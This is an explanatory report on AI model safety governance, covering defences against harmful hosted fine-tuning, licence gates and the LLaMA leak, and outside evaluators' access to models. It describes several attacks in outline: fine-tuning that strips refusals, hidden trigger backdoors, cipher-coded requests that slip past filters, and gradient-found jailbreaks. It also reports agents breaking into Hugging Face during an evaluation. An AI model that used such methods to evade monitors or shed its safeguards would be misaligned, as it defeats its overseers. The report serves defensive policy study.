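A host can mix safety examples, which show the model refusing harmful requests, into a customer's data without deciding whether the customer is honest. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was tuned on 100 harmful examples, adding 100 safety examples cut the rate of fully harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. When it was tuned on the Alpaca dataset, 500 safety examples cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did not reduce it further. In every case the tuned model remained less safe than the original.

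Emergent misalignment seems easier to repair. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, although it is unrelated to programming. The researchers caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to repair.

**Hardening the model.** Developers can also try to train a model so that later fine-tuning does less damage, but the published results are mixed. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares several defenses against harmful fine-tuning with adapters. In its tests, the learning rate affected harmful compliance far more than hardening did. At a low learning rate, harmful compliance was 0.7% with the paper's own method and 1.3% with no special hardening.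 At five times that learning rate, the figures were 61.0% and 67.5%.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) finds that such defences also erode as training continues. This is a serious problem for open weights, because whoever has them chooses the learning rate and how long to train. A host can cap both, so a defence too weak for an open release may still be useful in a fine-tuning service.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) tests a defence in that hosted setting, using a set of 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. It reports fewer harmful answers with little loss of performance on the customer's task, but its default test model, Llama-2-7B, dates from 2023. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks at another, so any single method may be less effective in practice.

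Testing a fine-tuned model before deployment can reveal a loss of refusals, even if harmless training data caused it. Testing works less well when someone has trained the model to misbehave only in response to a trigger. Qi, Zeng and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without the trigger. The rate was 63.3% when they added the trigger to the same requests, but a host that didn't know the trigger would see only the lower figure.

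In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried to close this gap by having an AI agent investigate each fine-tuning job. Schulman works at Thinking Machines and Carlini at Anthropic, and both companies have an interest in the result. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and run safety tests adapted to what it found. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

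The researchers tried the agent on eight kinds of harmful job from earlier studies, all of which had passed ordinary moderation, and on five harmless ones. It audited each job 20 times. The table shows how often it flagged the harmful jobs at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms.

| What the agent could do | Harmful audits flagged |
|---|---|
| Question the two models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard safety test | 19.4% |
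| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Read the data, question the models and adapt the safety test | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summarise the whole file and run code | 56.2% |

Combining sources helps because an agent that has read the training data can guess what the tuned model might be hiding and then prompt the model for it. With all the tools, the agent caught each of the eight kinds of harmful fine-tuning job at least some of the time. But an attacker who fails can try again, and the authors say attackers could still often get past the agent.

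Suppose a host runs 10,000 jobs and ten of them are harmful. At these rates, it would flag about six of the ten, along with about 100 harmless jobs. Staff could review that many by hand. But the false-alarm rate comes from only 100 audits of five harmless jobs, so 1% is a single audit, and a real host handles far more varied work. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the full set of tools caught only 6.2%. Having one agent review the findings of ten others caught 49.4% with no false alarms.

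Some of the false alarms were partly justified. The harmless jobs included fine-tuning on Alpaca and on a set of Kashmiri texts, and the agent noticed that training on such data had weakened the model's refusals. The host would want to know about this even though the customer had done nothing wrong.

Hosts can also examine the model's internal activity, which may reveal a problem before its answers do. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their tests of the model's answers still showed 0% misalignment. *CANARY* also looks for traces of harmful training in the model's internal states.

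Monitoring how a tuned model is used matters most when earlier checks have failed. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) measures how well different monitors recognise harmful requests written in cipher. On tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, a standard content filter caught at most 0.2% of them. A Claude model instructed to look for coded messages caught between 46% and 100%, depending on the cipher.

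The most reliable monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates the chance that a request is harmful. It caught 96.8% to 100% of harmful requests, including those in codes it had not trained on, and the researchers describe its false-alarm rate as low to moderate. The model has to decode a coded request before it can answer, so a probe can detect the meaning even when the text looks innocent. The researchers did not test the probe against people who knew about it and were trying to evade it.

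A stricter monitor also blocks more legitimate use. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) sets an internal check strictly enough to block every harmful sample in a reference set. Harmful training then did not raise compliance. The check let through all the safe samples in two of the three test sets, but blocked some in the third and hardest.

**Vetting customers and withdrawing models.** Microsoft's approval process for tuning GPT-5 and OpenAI's restriction of its service to existing customers both limit who can fine-tune. The defence papers discussed here don't measure the effect of either restriction. Vetting should discourage people who don't want their names attached to a harmful job, but it can't prevent a reputable company from weakening a model by accident. Withdrawing a model works for both accidents and misuse if the host finds out, but it can't take back answers the model has already given.

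### Does a model without refusals make dangerous capabilities available?

The 2023 experiments measured whether a model complied with harmful requests, not whether its answers would help anyone do harm. Qi, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't capture how realistic, practical or severe the harm would be, and that judging this would take experts in each field. Betley and colleagues say their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice.

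A tuned model may comply with harmful requests but give answers of little use. The Kashmiri model that Egler and colleagues tested sometimes failed to refuse, but its answers to those requests were neither very helpful nor coherent. *A Few Steps Further* accounts for this by counting an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability.

GPT-4 kept most of its ability after harmful tuning. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, fell from 85.1% to 82.1%. Zhan and colleagues also report that it gave useful answers about modifying weapons and cultivating a dangerous bacterium. They judged these answers by reading them, so it is unclear whether someone could have acted on them successfully. These results suggest that fine-tuning made most of GPT-4's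 existing ability available for harmful requests, and that the danger depended on how much GPT-4 knew.

Customers also use fine-tuning to add skills, so a fine-tuned model can exceed the base model's abilities. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* cites a version of GPT-4o that reached a leading score on a software engineering test after training on expert demonstrations. Someone with good data on a dangerous subject might improve a model in the same way, but that person would already have expert material, which is much harder to get than ten examples of compliance.

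The danger added by a tunable hosted model also depends on what open models can already do. In 2023 Zhan and colleagues found that open models struggled with one of the weapons questions that their tuned GPT-4 answered, so access to GPT-4 gave a malicious user more help than open models did. Today anyone can tune open-weight models far newer than GPT-4.1, so the extra danger from a tunable GPT-4.1 is probably small. It would grow if a host allowed fine-tuning of a model well ahead of the best open-weight models.

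The host's remaining control also helps limit misuse, especially in long projects, which give the host many chances to catch a harmful request. Someone who needs only one answer may get it before the host reacts. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of catching each harmful request, it would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 requests. In practice the chances aren't independent. The standard filter that missed nearly all the coded requests would keep missing them, however many the user sent.

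Monitoring is therefore more reliable against accidents than against determined attackers. When a company unintentionally weakens a model's safety training, harmful requests and replies are undisguised, so ordinary tests and filters have a good chance of catching them. When someone is trying to deceive the host, measured detection rates range from almost zero with a standard filter to nearly complete with a probe, but the probe has not yet been tested against attackers who adapt to it.

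## Does a licence gate keep weights from spreading?

A licence gate can slow the spread of weights and give the developer someone to hold responsible, but it can't reliably stop that spread. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model were on public file-sharing networks a week after the company offered them to approved researchers. Later Llama gates aren't meant to stop copying, because the licence lets anyone who accepts it post the files elsewhere.

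### What different gates check

The lightest gate only requires users to click to accept the terms. The developer can later argue that these users agreed, but may struggle to show who they were.

Hugging Face's gated repositories also collect contact details. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, publishers can add fields to the request form to ask about an applicant's employer or plans. By default, Hugging Face approves every request automatically, without checking whether the answers are true.

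A publisher can instead approve or reject each request by hand, and Hugging Face doesn't let a rejected user apply again. The publisher can also download a report of who has access. Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, not to whole organisations, but an approved engineer can easily give a colleague a copy of the files.

Manual approval can be slow and inconsistent. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user complains of a long wait for access to several Llama 3 models. Another thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, is about someone Meta had approved on its own website but not on Hugging Face. A reply explains that Meta's staff make these decisions. In both threads, people suggest looking for an ungated copy.

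Some applicants are turned away. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user called hallowheart asked Meta to reverse its refusal of access to its SAM 3 image models. The user gave an affiliation with China's Harbin Institute of Technology and described an academic robotics project. The US government has restricted exports to that university since 2020, but the post doesn't give Meta's reason.

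None of these gates verifies that applicants are who they claim to be. A stricter developer could check a passport or confirm an applicant's job with the employer. It could also sign a contract that makes a named institution responsible for storing the weights securely and controlling who uses them. The US National Institutes of Health similarly require an official of the researcher's institution to co-sign applications for sensitive genetic data.

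| Gate | What the developer checks | How an unwanted applicant could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Click to accept terms | Nothing about the person | Click |
| Automatic approval | Whether the form is complete | Give false details |
| Manual approval | Whether the stated details look acceptable | Invent a plausible affiliation or purpose |
| Verified identity | Whether the applicant is the person named | Recruit someone who would pass |
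| Contract with an institution | Whether the institution accepts responsibility | Get access as a member of its staff |

Stricter checks reduce the number of careless or hostile recipients, but none of them stops an approved recipient from copying the files.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would approve researchers case by case, and it invited applications from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. The licence allowed only noncommercial research. The announcement gave no estimate of how many people Meta would approve.

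On Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. In a torrent, people who have downloaded a file send pieces of it to others. There is no central copy to delete, so the file stays available as long as enough people keep sharing it.

CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public. Someone had proposed adding a torrent link for the model to Meta's GitHub page. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

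Meta then asked websites to take copies down. Hugging Face removed the repositories that Meta reported on 6 March. Two weeks later, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository with a script that downloaded the weights from another site. GitHub disabled it and other users' copies of it the next day, 403 repositories in all.

The owner of llama-dl objected that copyright didn't protect the material, and GitHub put it back, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. GitHub restores disputed material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner starts legal action, as its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains. About a year after the leak, Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action over it.

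The takedowns therefore removed some convenient copies and, for a short time, an easy way to download the model, but they did not affect the torrents. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the result was "the worst place of all", because most of the public still lacked access while any malicious person who looked for the model could find it.

In June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta about the leak. They said Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to prevent copying. They also asked whether Meta had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own machines, either of which would have let researchers use the model without receiving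 the files.

Meta instead loosened its restrictions, releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that also allowed most commercial uses. Downloads were still gated, but access was much easier to get. Applicants read the licence, filled in their details and ticked a box, and could expect approval within one working day, according to Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face*.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, has a stricter gate. DeepMind described the model in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing its code, and many scientists objected that they couldn't check or build on the work. In November 2024, DeepMind published the code and began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them.

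DeepMind decides who gets the weights and allows only noncommercial use. Recipients may share the files within their organisation but not outside it, and may not use the model's predictions to train a similar model. No leak comparable to LLaMA's has become widely known, but private copying could easily go unnoticed.

People also had less reason to spread AlphaFold 3's weights, because researchers could already use the model for noncommercial work through a free website, with some limits. The same month that DeepMind opened applications, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which had a similar design and, they reported, comparable accuracy. Anyone could download it and use it commercially. The gate may have kept AlphaFold 3's own weights from spreading, but it didn't stop others from building a substitute.

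### What Llama's licence forbids

Meta has stopped developing Llama, but the Llama licence still applies to the many models in circulation. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found in August 2026 that Meta had moved some linked pages without changing the substance of the licence.

Some terms limit what people may do with the models. Tech Jacks Solutions lists illegal activity, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and unauthorised medical or legal advice among the prohibited uses. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* also prohibits using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, so an electricity company could use it for other work but not to manage the grid. Researchers and government agencies can ask Meta for exceptions.

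Other terms depend on the user's size or location. A company must ask Meta for a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the relevant Llama version came out. For Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text, Meta grants no rights to people living in the European Union or to companies based there. A company based elsewhere may still sell in the EU a product built on these models, and staff in its EU offices may work on that product.

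The licence allows redistribution. Anyone who passes on the models must include the licence and a short notice, and products built on them must display "Built with Llama". Meta gives the example of a developer who runs an online library and offers Llama 3.2 for download. The ungated copies that forum users recommend can therefore be legal. People who download them are supposed to follow Meta's terms, but Meta doesn't learn who they are.

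DeepMind's ban on sharing weights outside an organisation is much closer to an attempt at containment. Such a ban also matters under US export rules, which define "published" partly by whether recipients are free to pass the material on.

### The move to permissive licences

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, rejects Meta's use of the term for Llama. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argues that open source should mean unrestricted use. The dispute has legal consequences because the EU AI Act gives certain exemptions only to models under a free and open-source licence.

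Several large developers now use licences without such restrictions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss-120b. Both licences let people use, change and redistribute a model for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they keep the required notices. Willison (2026) reported in *Inkling* that Thinking Machines also chose Apache 2.0 for its first model.

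*Life After Llama* reports that Meta kept the weights of its new Muse Spark model private in April 2026. In August, the company released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) welcomed the licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock of OpenUK, an open-technology organisation, said the new licence has no commercial restrictions. Meta also promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026).

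A developer can still require people to fill in a form before they download a model with a permissive licence. The developer would learn who downloaded the model from its own page, but the first person to do so could legally post an open copy.

### What happens to the terms as models are copied

Licence terms often disappear when people modify a model and publish the result. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the lineage of nearly two million models on Hugging Face and compared each model's licence with that of the model it came from. Licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, often in breach of the original terms.

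*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into the software that uses them, using data on 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, the application's developer had dropped the restrictive terms by putting a permissive licence on the whole application.

Both studies compare the licences people declare, not how they use the models. A programmer may pick a permissive licence out of habit and never do anything that Meta forbids. But the next user sees only the permissive licence, has no reason to suspect that Meta forbids some uses, and may break its terms without meaning to.

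People also often remove safeguards deliberately. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. They add that models are often modified several times in different countries, which makes it harder to work out who is responsible for harm.

### Can a developer enforce its terms?

A developer has two main legal grounds for action, contract and copyright. A contract binds people who accept its terms, so it works best against the original recipient. Someone who finds the weights on a torrent hasn't accepted the terms. The developer would normally rely on copyright against that person, but it's unclear whether copyright covers weights.

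US copyright protects creative work by human authors. The developer's staff choose the training data and design the training process, but software sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. A developer could argue that the human choices are enough. Its opponents could answer that the numbers are the output of a mechanical calculation, however much it cost. The llama-dl dispute could have tested part of this question, but apparently never reached a court.

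In the better-known litigation over LLaMA, described in Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*, Sarah Silverman and other writers claimed, among other things, that the model was itself a "derivative work" of their books. The judge rejected that claim. The ruling limits the writers' rights over the model but doesn't decide whether Meta has a copyright in it.

While weights remain confidential, a developer could also use trade-secret law to sue an approved researcher who broke a promise of secrecy. Once the files have been on public networks for months, though, it is hard to argue that they are still secret, which weakens the developer's claim.

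Despite these doubts, a legal threat can work against someone the developer can identify. By May 2026, a company acting for Meta had sent a legal notice to the Heretic project, which makes software for removing refusals from models. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that the project removed all its modified Llama models from the repositories it controlled. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* gives the same account.

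The removal had limited reach because Heretic kept its software online and couldn't recall copies already downloaded. It set up a mirror in Germany and planned more, along with ways to keep its other models available without relying on a single hosting company. But the notice showed that Meta was still prepared to enforce its Llama rights three years after the first leak.

Under the Llama 3 terms, Meta can also terminate the licence for any breach and require the user to delete the weights immediately, according to ConductAtlas. A business that has built a product on Llama would take that seriously, but Meta would have much more trouble making an anonymous user delete the weights or checking that they had.

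### The arithmetic of leaks

The more people receive the weights, the harder it is to prevent a leak, even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. Let p be the chance that any one recipient leaks the weights, on purpose or by accident. The chance that this person doesn't leak them is 1 − p. If N recipients behave independently, the chance that none of them leaks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

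P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose p is 0.1%, so that each recipient has one chance in a thousand of leaking the weights.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

If each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, a leak becomes more likely than not at 693 recipients. NTIA raised the figure of 10,000 when it asked how many recipients make weights widely available. With that many, a developer who wanted to keep the risk of a leak below 5% would need each recipient's chance of leaking to be about one in 195,000, and no form on a website could provide that assurance.

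These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured p. LLaMA leaked at least once, but without the number of approved researchers we can't calculate a leak rate. Even then, a rate from one release would be weak evidence about other models and other groups of users.

The formula also assumes that every recipient is equally risky. Suppose 999 recipients each have a 0.01% chance of leaking the weights and one has a 50% chance. The average is about 0.06%, for which the formula gives a 45% chance of a leak. The true figure is 55%, mostly because of one person. Careful vetting that excluded this person would cut the risk to about 10%, which is a good reason to approve requests manually rather than through an automatic form.

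Leaks may also not be independent. Suppose 1,000 recipients all store the weights with the same software, which has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw. If it does, each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, and otherwise nobody leaks them. Each recipient's overall risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak is only 10%, compared with 63% if leaks were independent. The expected number of leaks is the same in both cases because a flaw would probably cause several leaks at once.

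Shared motives can have the same effect. Perhaps no recipient has any reason to leak an unremarkable model, while many recipients of a famous one may feel pressure from friends or online communities to share it. So a developer can't assume that a gate that kept one model from leaking will do the same for the next.

If the 0.1% applies to each year, the chance of a leak from 1,000 recipients over five years is 99.3%. An institution may also count as one recipient while giving dozens of staff access, and outsiders may break into its computers. But weights lose value as better models appear, so a leak after three years may do much less harm than one in the first week.

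### What a gate can do without containing the weights

A gate can discourage people who want to follow the rules. After LLaMA leaked, researchers at Stanford used it to build Alpaca, a version that followed instructions. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that they withheld Alpaca's weights while they talked with Meta, although anyone could already find the original online. The article adds that bad actors would just use the leaked model. Deterrence therefore works best on reputable institutions and companies, which may not be the users a developer worries about most.

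A gate can also delay the spread of weights. LLaMA's gate did so for only a week, but a developer may need a limited period to find problems before a planned public release. According to Hugging Face, publishers commonly use gates to provide early research models before releasing them more widely. Casper and colleagues recommend developing such staged releases further, because developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their safeguards while they still control most of the copies. Even an early leak would then do less harm, as long as the model was fit for release anyway.

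Gates can help a developer trace a leak to its source. The developer can give each recipient a slightly different copy of the weights, with changes too small to affect the model's answers. Analytics India Magazine reported that the LLaMA files on the torrent included a code that could identify the person who leaked them. Meta hadn't acted on it in the first few days. A more careful leaker might remove such a code, or compare two recipients' copies to find the differences. If a thief leaked a stolen copy, the code could point to an innocent researcher.

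Identifying the leaker helps the developer most if the leaker has something to lose. An anonymous user with a throwaway email address risks little more than a blocked account. A university that has signed a contract could face a claim for damages and lose access to later models, so it has good reason to limit who can reach the files and to keep a record of who does. But such contracts require the developer to negotiate with each institution, and independent researchers and small companies may never get access.

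## What does structured research access provide?

Structured research access lets selected outsiders examine a model more closely than customers can, usually without receiving its weights. They may see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, test a version without safeguards or read the developer's internal test results. In most cases the developer decides who gets access and what they see, and researchers dispute whether it should.

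### From controlled use to research access

The term originally covered offering AI to anyone, not just researchers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them its files. It describes two sets of controls. Use controls limit who can use the model and for what, for example by vetting customers or capping queries. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those limits by retraining the model or building a copy.

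Both work best when the model stays on the developer's machines. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried that its replies were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. People either couldn't use the model or found substitute code online and could use all of it. Withholding the code couldn't block bad uses while allowing good ones. A developer that hosts the model can accept or refuse each request.

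Shevlane's main example of structured access was OpenAI's API for GPT-3, so the term in its original sense includes ordinary inference APIs and hosted fine-tuning. Research was one of many possible uses. For instance, an outside researcher could send the developer an analysis program to run on the model, and the developer would return the results. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial users have.

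Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, then focused on research. They asked what access safety researchers need and proposed "research APIs" to provide it. Much of the later writing on structured access concerns this narrower use.

### Why outputs are not enough

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. In 32 of the papers, the researchers studied a model that they or their employer had built. Another 22 papers used open-source models, and only six relied on an API alone. None of those six was among the 25 papers on the inner workings of models. The sample overstates the share of papers by insiders because the search began with papers from five AI companies and research groups.

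Seven of the interviewees, all at universities, said that access often determined which projects they pursued. A lack of information also led to mistakes. One author had attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never been trained that way.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that tests of outputs can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of beginning its reply to a harmful request with "Sure". A tester who sees only the text must send the request about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that reply at least once, since the chance of missing it every time is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A tester who sees the output probabilities can read the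 0.1% from a single query.

Outputs also don't show why a model didn't give a dangerous answer. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but refuse, or a filter may have blocked the reply. Evaluators can tell these apart if they can switch off the filters and test a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't had the training that makes a model refuse. This matters because someone else may later remove the refusals, as the fine-tuning experiments showed.

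Gradients help testers find the inputs most likely to cause a failure. Training uses gradients to calculate how to change the weights, but a tester can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful reply more likely. Casper, Ezell and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. Researchers developed the prompts on an open-source model and then tried them on the closed ones. Evaluators with access to a closed model's gradients could develop the prompts on that model directly.

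A model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing an input, can provide evidence that its answers don't. Casper, Ezell and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor who can only test outputs can only collect examples in which it doesn't. With internal access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, though the classifier may just be a poor one. OpenAI's researchers found GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature by reading its activations, which an outsider with an ordinary API could not have done.

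*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for simpler, black-box tests. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and says that such tests carry fewer risks than deeper access, work on any kind of model, and show how the system would behave in practice. It does not settle when an auditor needs more. Bucknall and Trager found that outputs alone were enough for many evaluations at the time, but might not be for future models. More broadly, they found that limited access often holds safety research back. The case for deeper access is strongest when a developer wants to claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous.

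| What the researcher can use | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Many outputs | Does the model ever do this? |
| Output probabilities | How likely is it to do this, even if only rarely? |
| A version without refusals or filters | What could it do if someone removed its safeguards? |
| Fine-tuning | Can a little more training bring out a hidden ability? |
| Gradients | Which inputs are most likely to make it fail? |
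| Activations, to read | Does it register something that its answers don't reveal? |
| Activations, to change | Which part of the model causes the behaviour? |
| Snapshots from training, or models of several sizes | When, or at what size, does the behaviour appear? |
| Training data and internal test records | Where did the behaviour come from, and what did the developer already know? |

### How researchers get access

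**Company programmes** mostly make ordinary access cheaper. OpenAI's researcher access programme, for example, subsidises queries to its models for researchers OpenAI selects. This helps academics who need thousands of answers for a reliable result, but it doesn't give them access to the model's internals.

**Government institutes** can get more access. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute helpful-only versions of its models and let it test them with some safeguards switched off, to look for weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse. The company and the institute agree on what access to give and what to publish.

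**Remote access to open-weight models** lets researchers study large models without owning the hardware, and the developer has no say over who takes part or what they publish. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service based at Northeastern University, runs models such as Llama 3.1 405B and lets researchers read and change their activations over the internet. Casper and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on open-weight models that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. But researchers can't use this route to answer questions about a particular closed model, such as whether its own safeguards work.

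**Working on the developer's premises** gives evaluators the most flexible access to a closed model. They use the company's devices and can talk to its staff, but they do not leave with a copy of the weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's on-site inspections.

**Protected computing environments** are meant to give the same assurance through technology. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted and isolated, even from the machine's owner. The developer can put in the weights and the evaluator its test questions, and each side sees only the agreed results. Because the developer doesn't see the questions, it can't train the model to pass them. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute, using GPT-2, a small, old model, in place of a proprietary one. According to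 *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, these privacy tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

In a simpler version, the developer gives evaluators a mock model and mock data to write their tests with, then runs those tests on the real model. This requires no special hardware.

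A developer could also send weights to vetted researchers, as Meta did with LLaMA, at the risk of a leak. The other routes to closed models keep the weights in the developer's hands or in an enclave. That doesn't always keep them secret. Each matrix of weights W in a model turns one list of numbers, h, into another, z:

z = Wh

Someone who sees h and z for enough inputs can solve for W as a set of simultaneous equations. Solving for a matrix that takes in 8,192 numbers requires 8,192 independent pairs, which a few long prompts could supply. For this reason, Casper, Ezell and colleagues say that forbidding developers to share weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security. A small subset of the weights may be harmless to share, and some activations may reveal the weights. They suggest a process in which the developer can object to a particular request and someone adjudicates.

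*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, treats such leaks as one of several threats, alongside manipulation of the model and its use as a weapon. It offers a matrix that matches types of access to risks, and recommends that access expire after a set time.

### What evaluators are supposed to get, and what they got

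According to *Expanding External Access*, evaluators need information and time as well as access to the model. The paper defines three levels that combine model access and information.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, sometimes with refusals or filters removed | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
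| AL2 | Also output probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its tests and how well its filters perform | A large gain in capability |
| AL3 | Also gradients, all activations and fine-tuning with any loss function | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

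The levels are an attempt to interpret the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative all count as appropriate, but the Code does not specify what kind of access each involves. The paper matches these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which is its own interpretation and is not binding.

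The Code is more specific about time, calling for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4, which came out before the Code, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose evaluators included Apollo Research and the UK institute. With less than about three weeks, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they find mainly the obvious problems. Giving them more time may force the developer to delay a release, and the model may change before the release anyway.

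Evaluators have also had to take some information on trust. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested an OpenAI model in 2025, OpenAI attested that METR's findings didn't contradict its internal results. METR could report this assurance but couldn't use it to check OpenAI's results.

The Code also covers models already on the market. It calls on signatories to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions, including one with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than others already considered safe. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

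Some evaluators now argue that even a month of testing a finished model would come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites as an example the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The behaviour arose well before release, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Outsiders with only API access can't see these procedures.

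### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee level" access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine.

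OpenAI announced four partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, calling its access "not comparable" to that of an employee.

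Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, studying how well the company's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They can also read selected internal tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. It must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access.

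Transluce controls what its report says, except that OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and it can't publish results about unreleased models. The restriction on unreleased models may matter more, because models that companies use only internally pose some of the risks that led them to invite evaluators in. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the full report, including what is withheld from the public.

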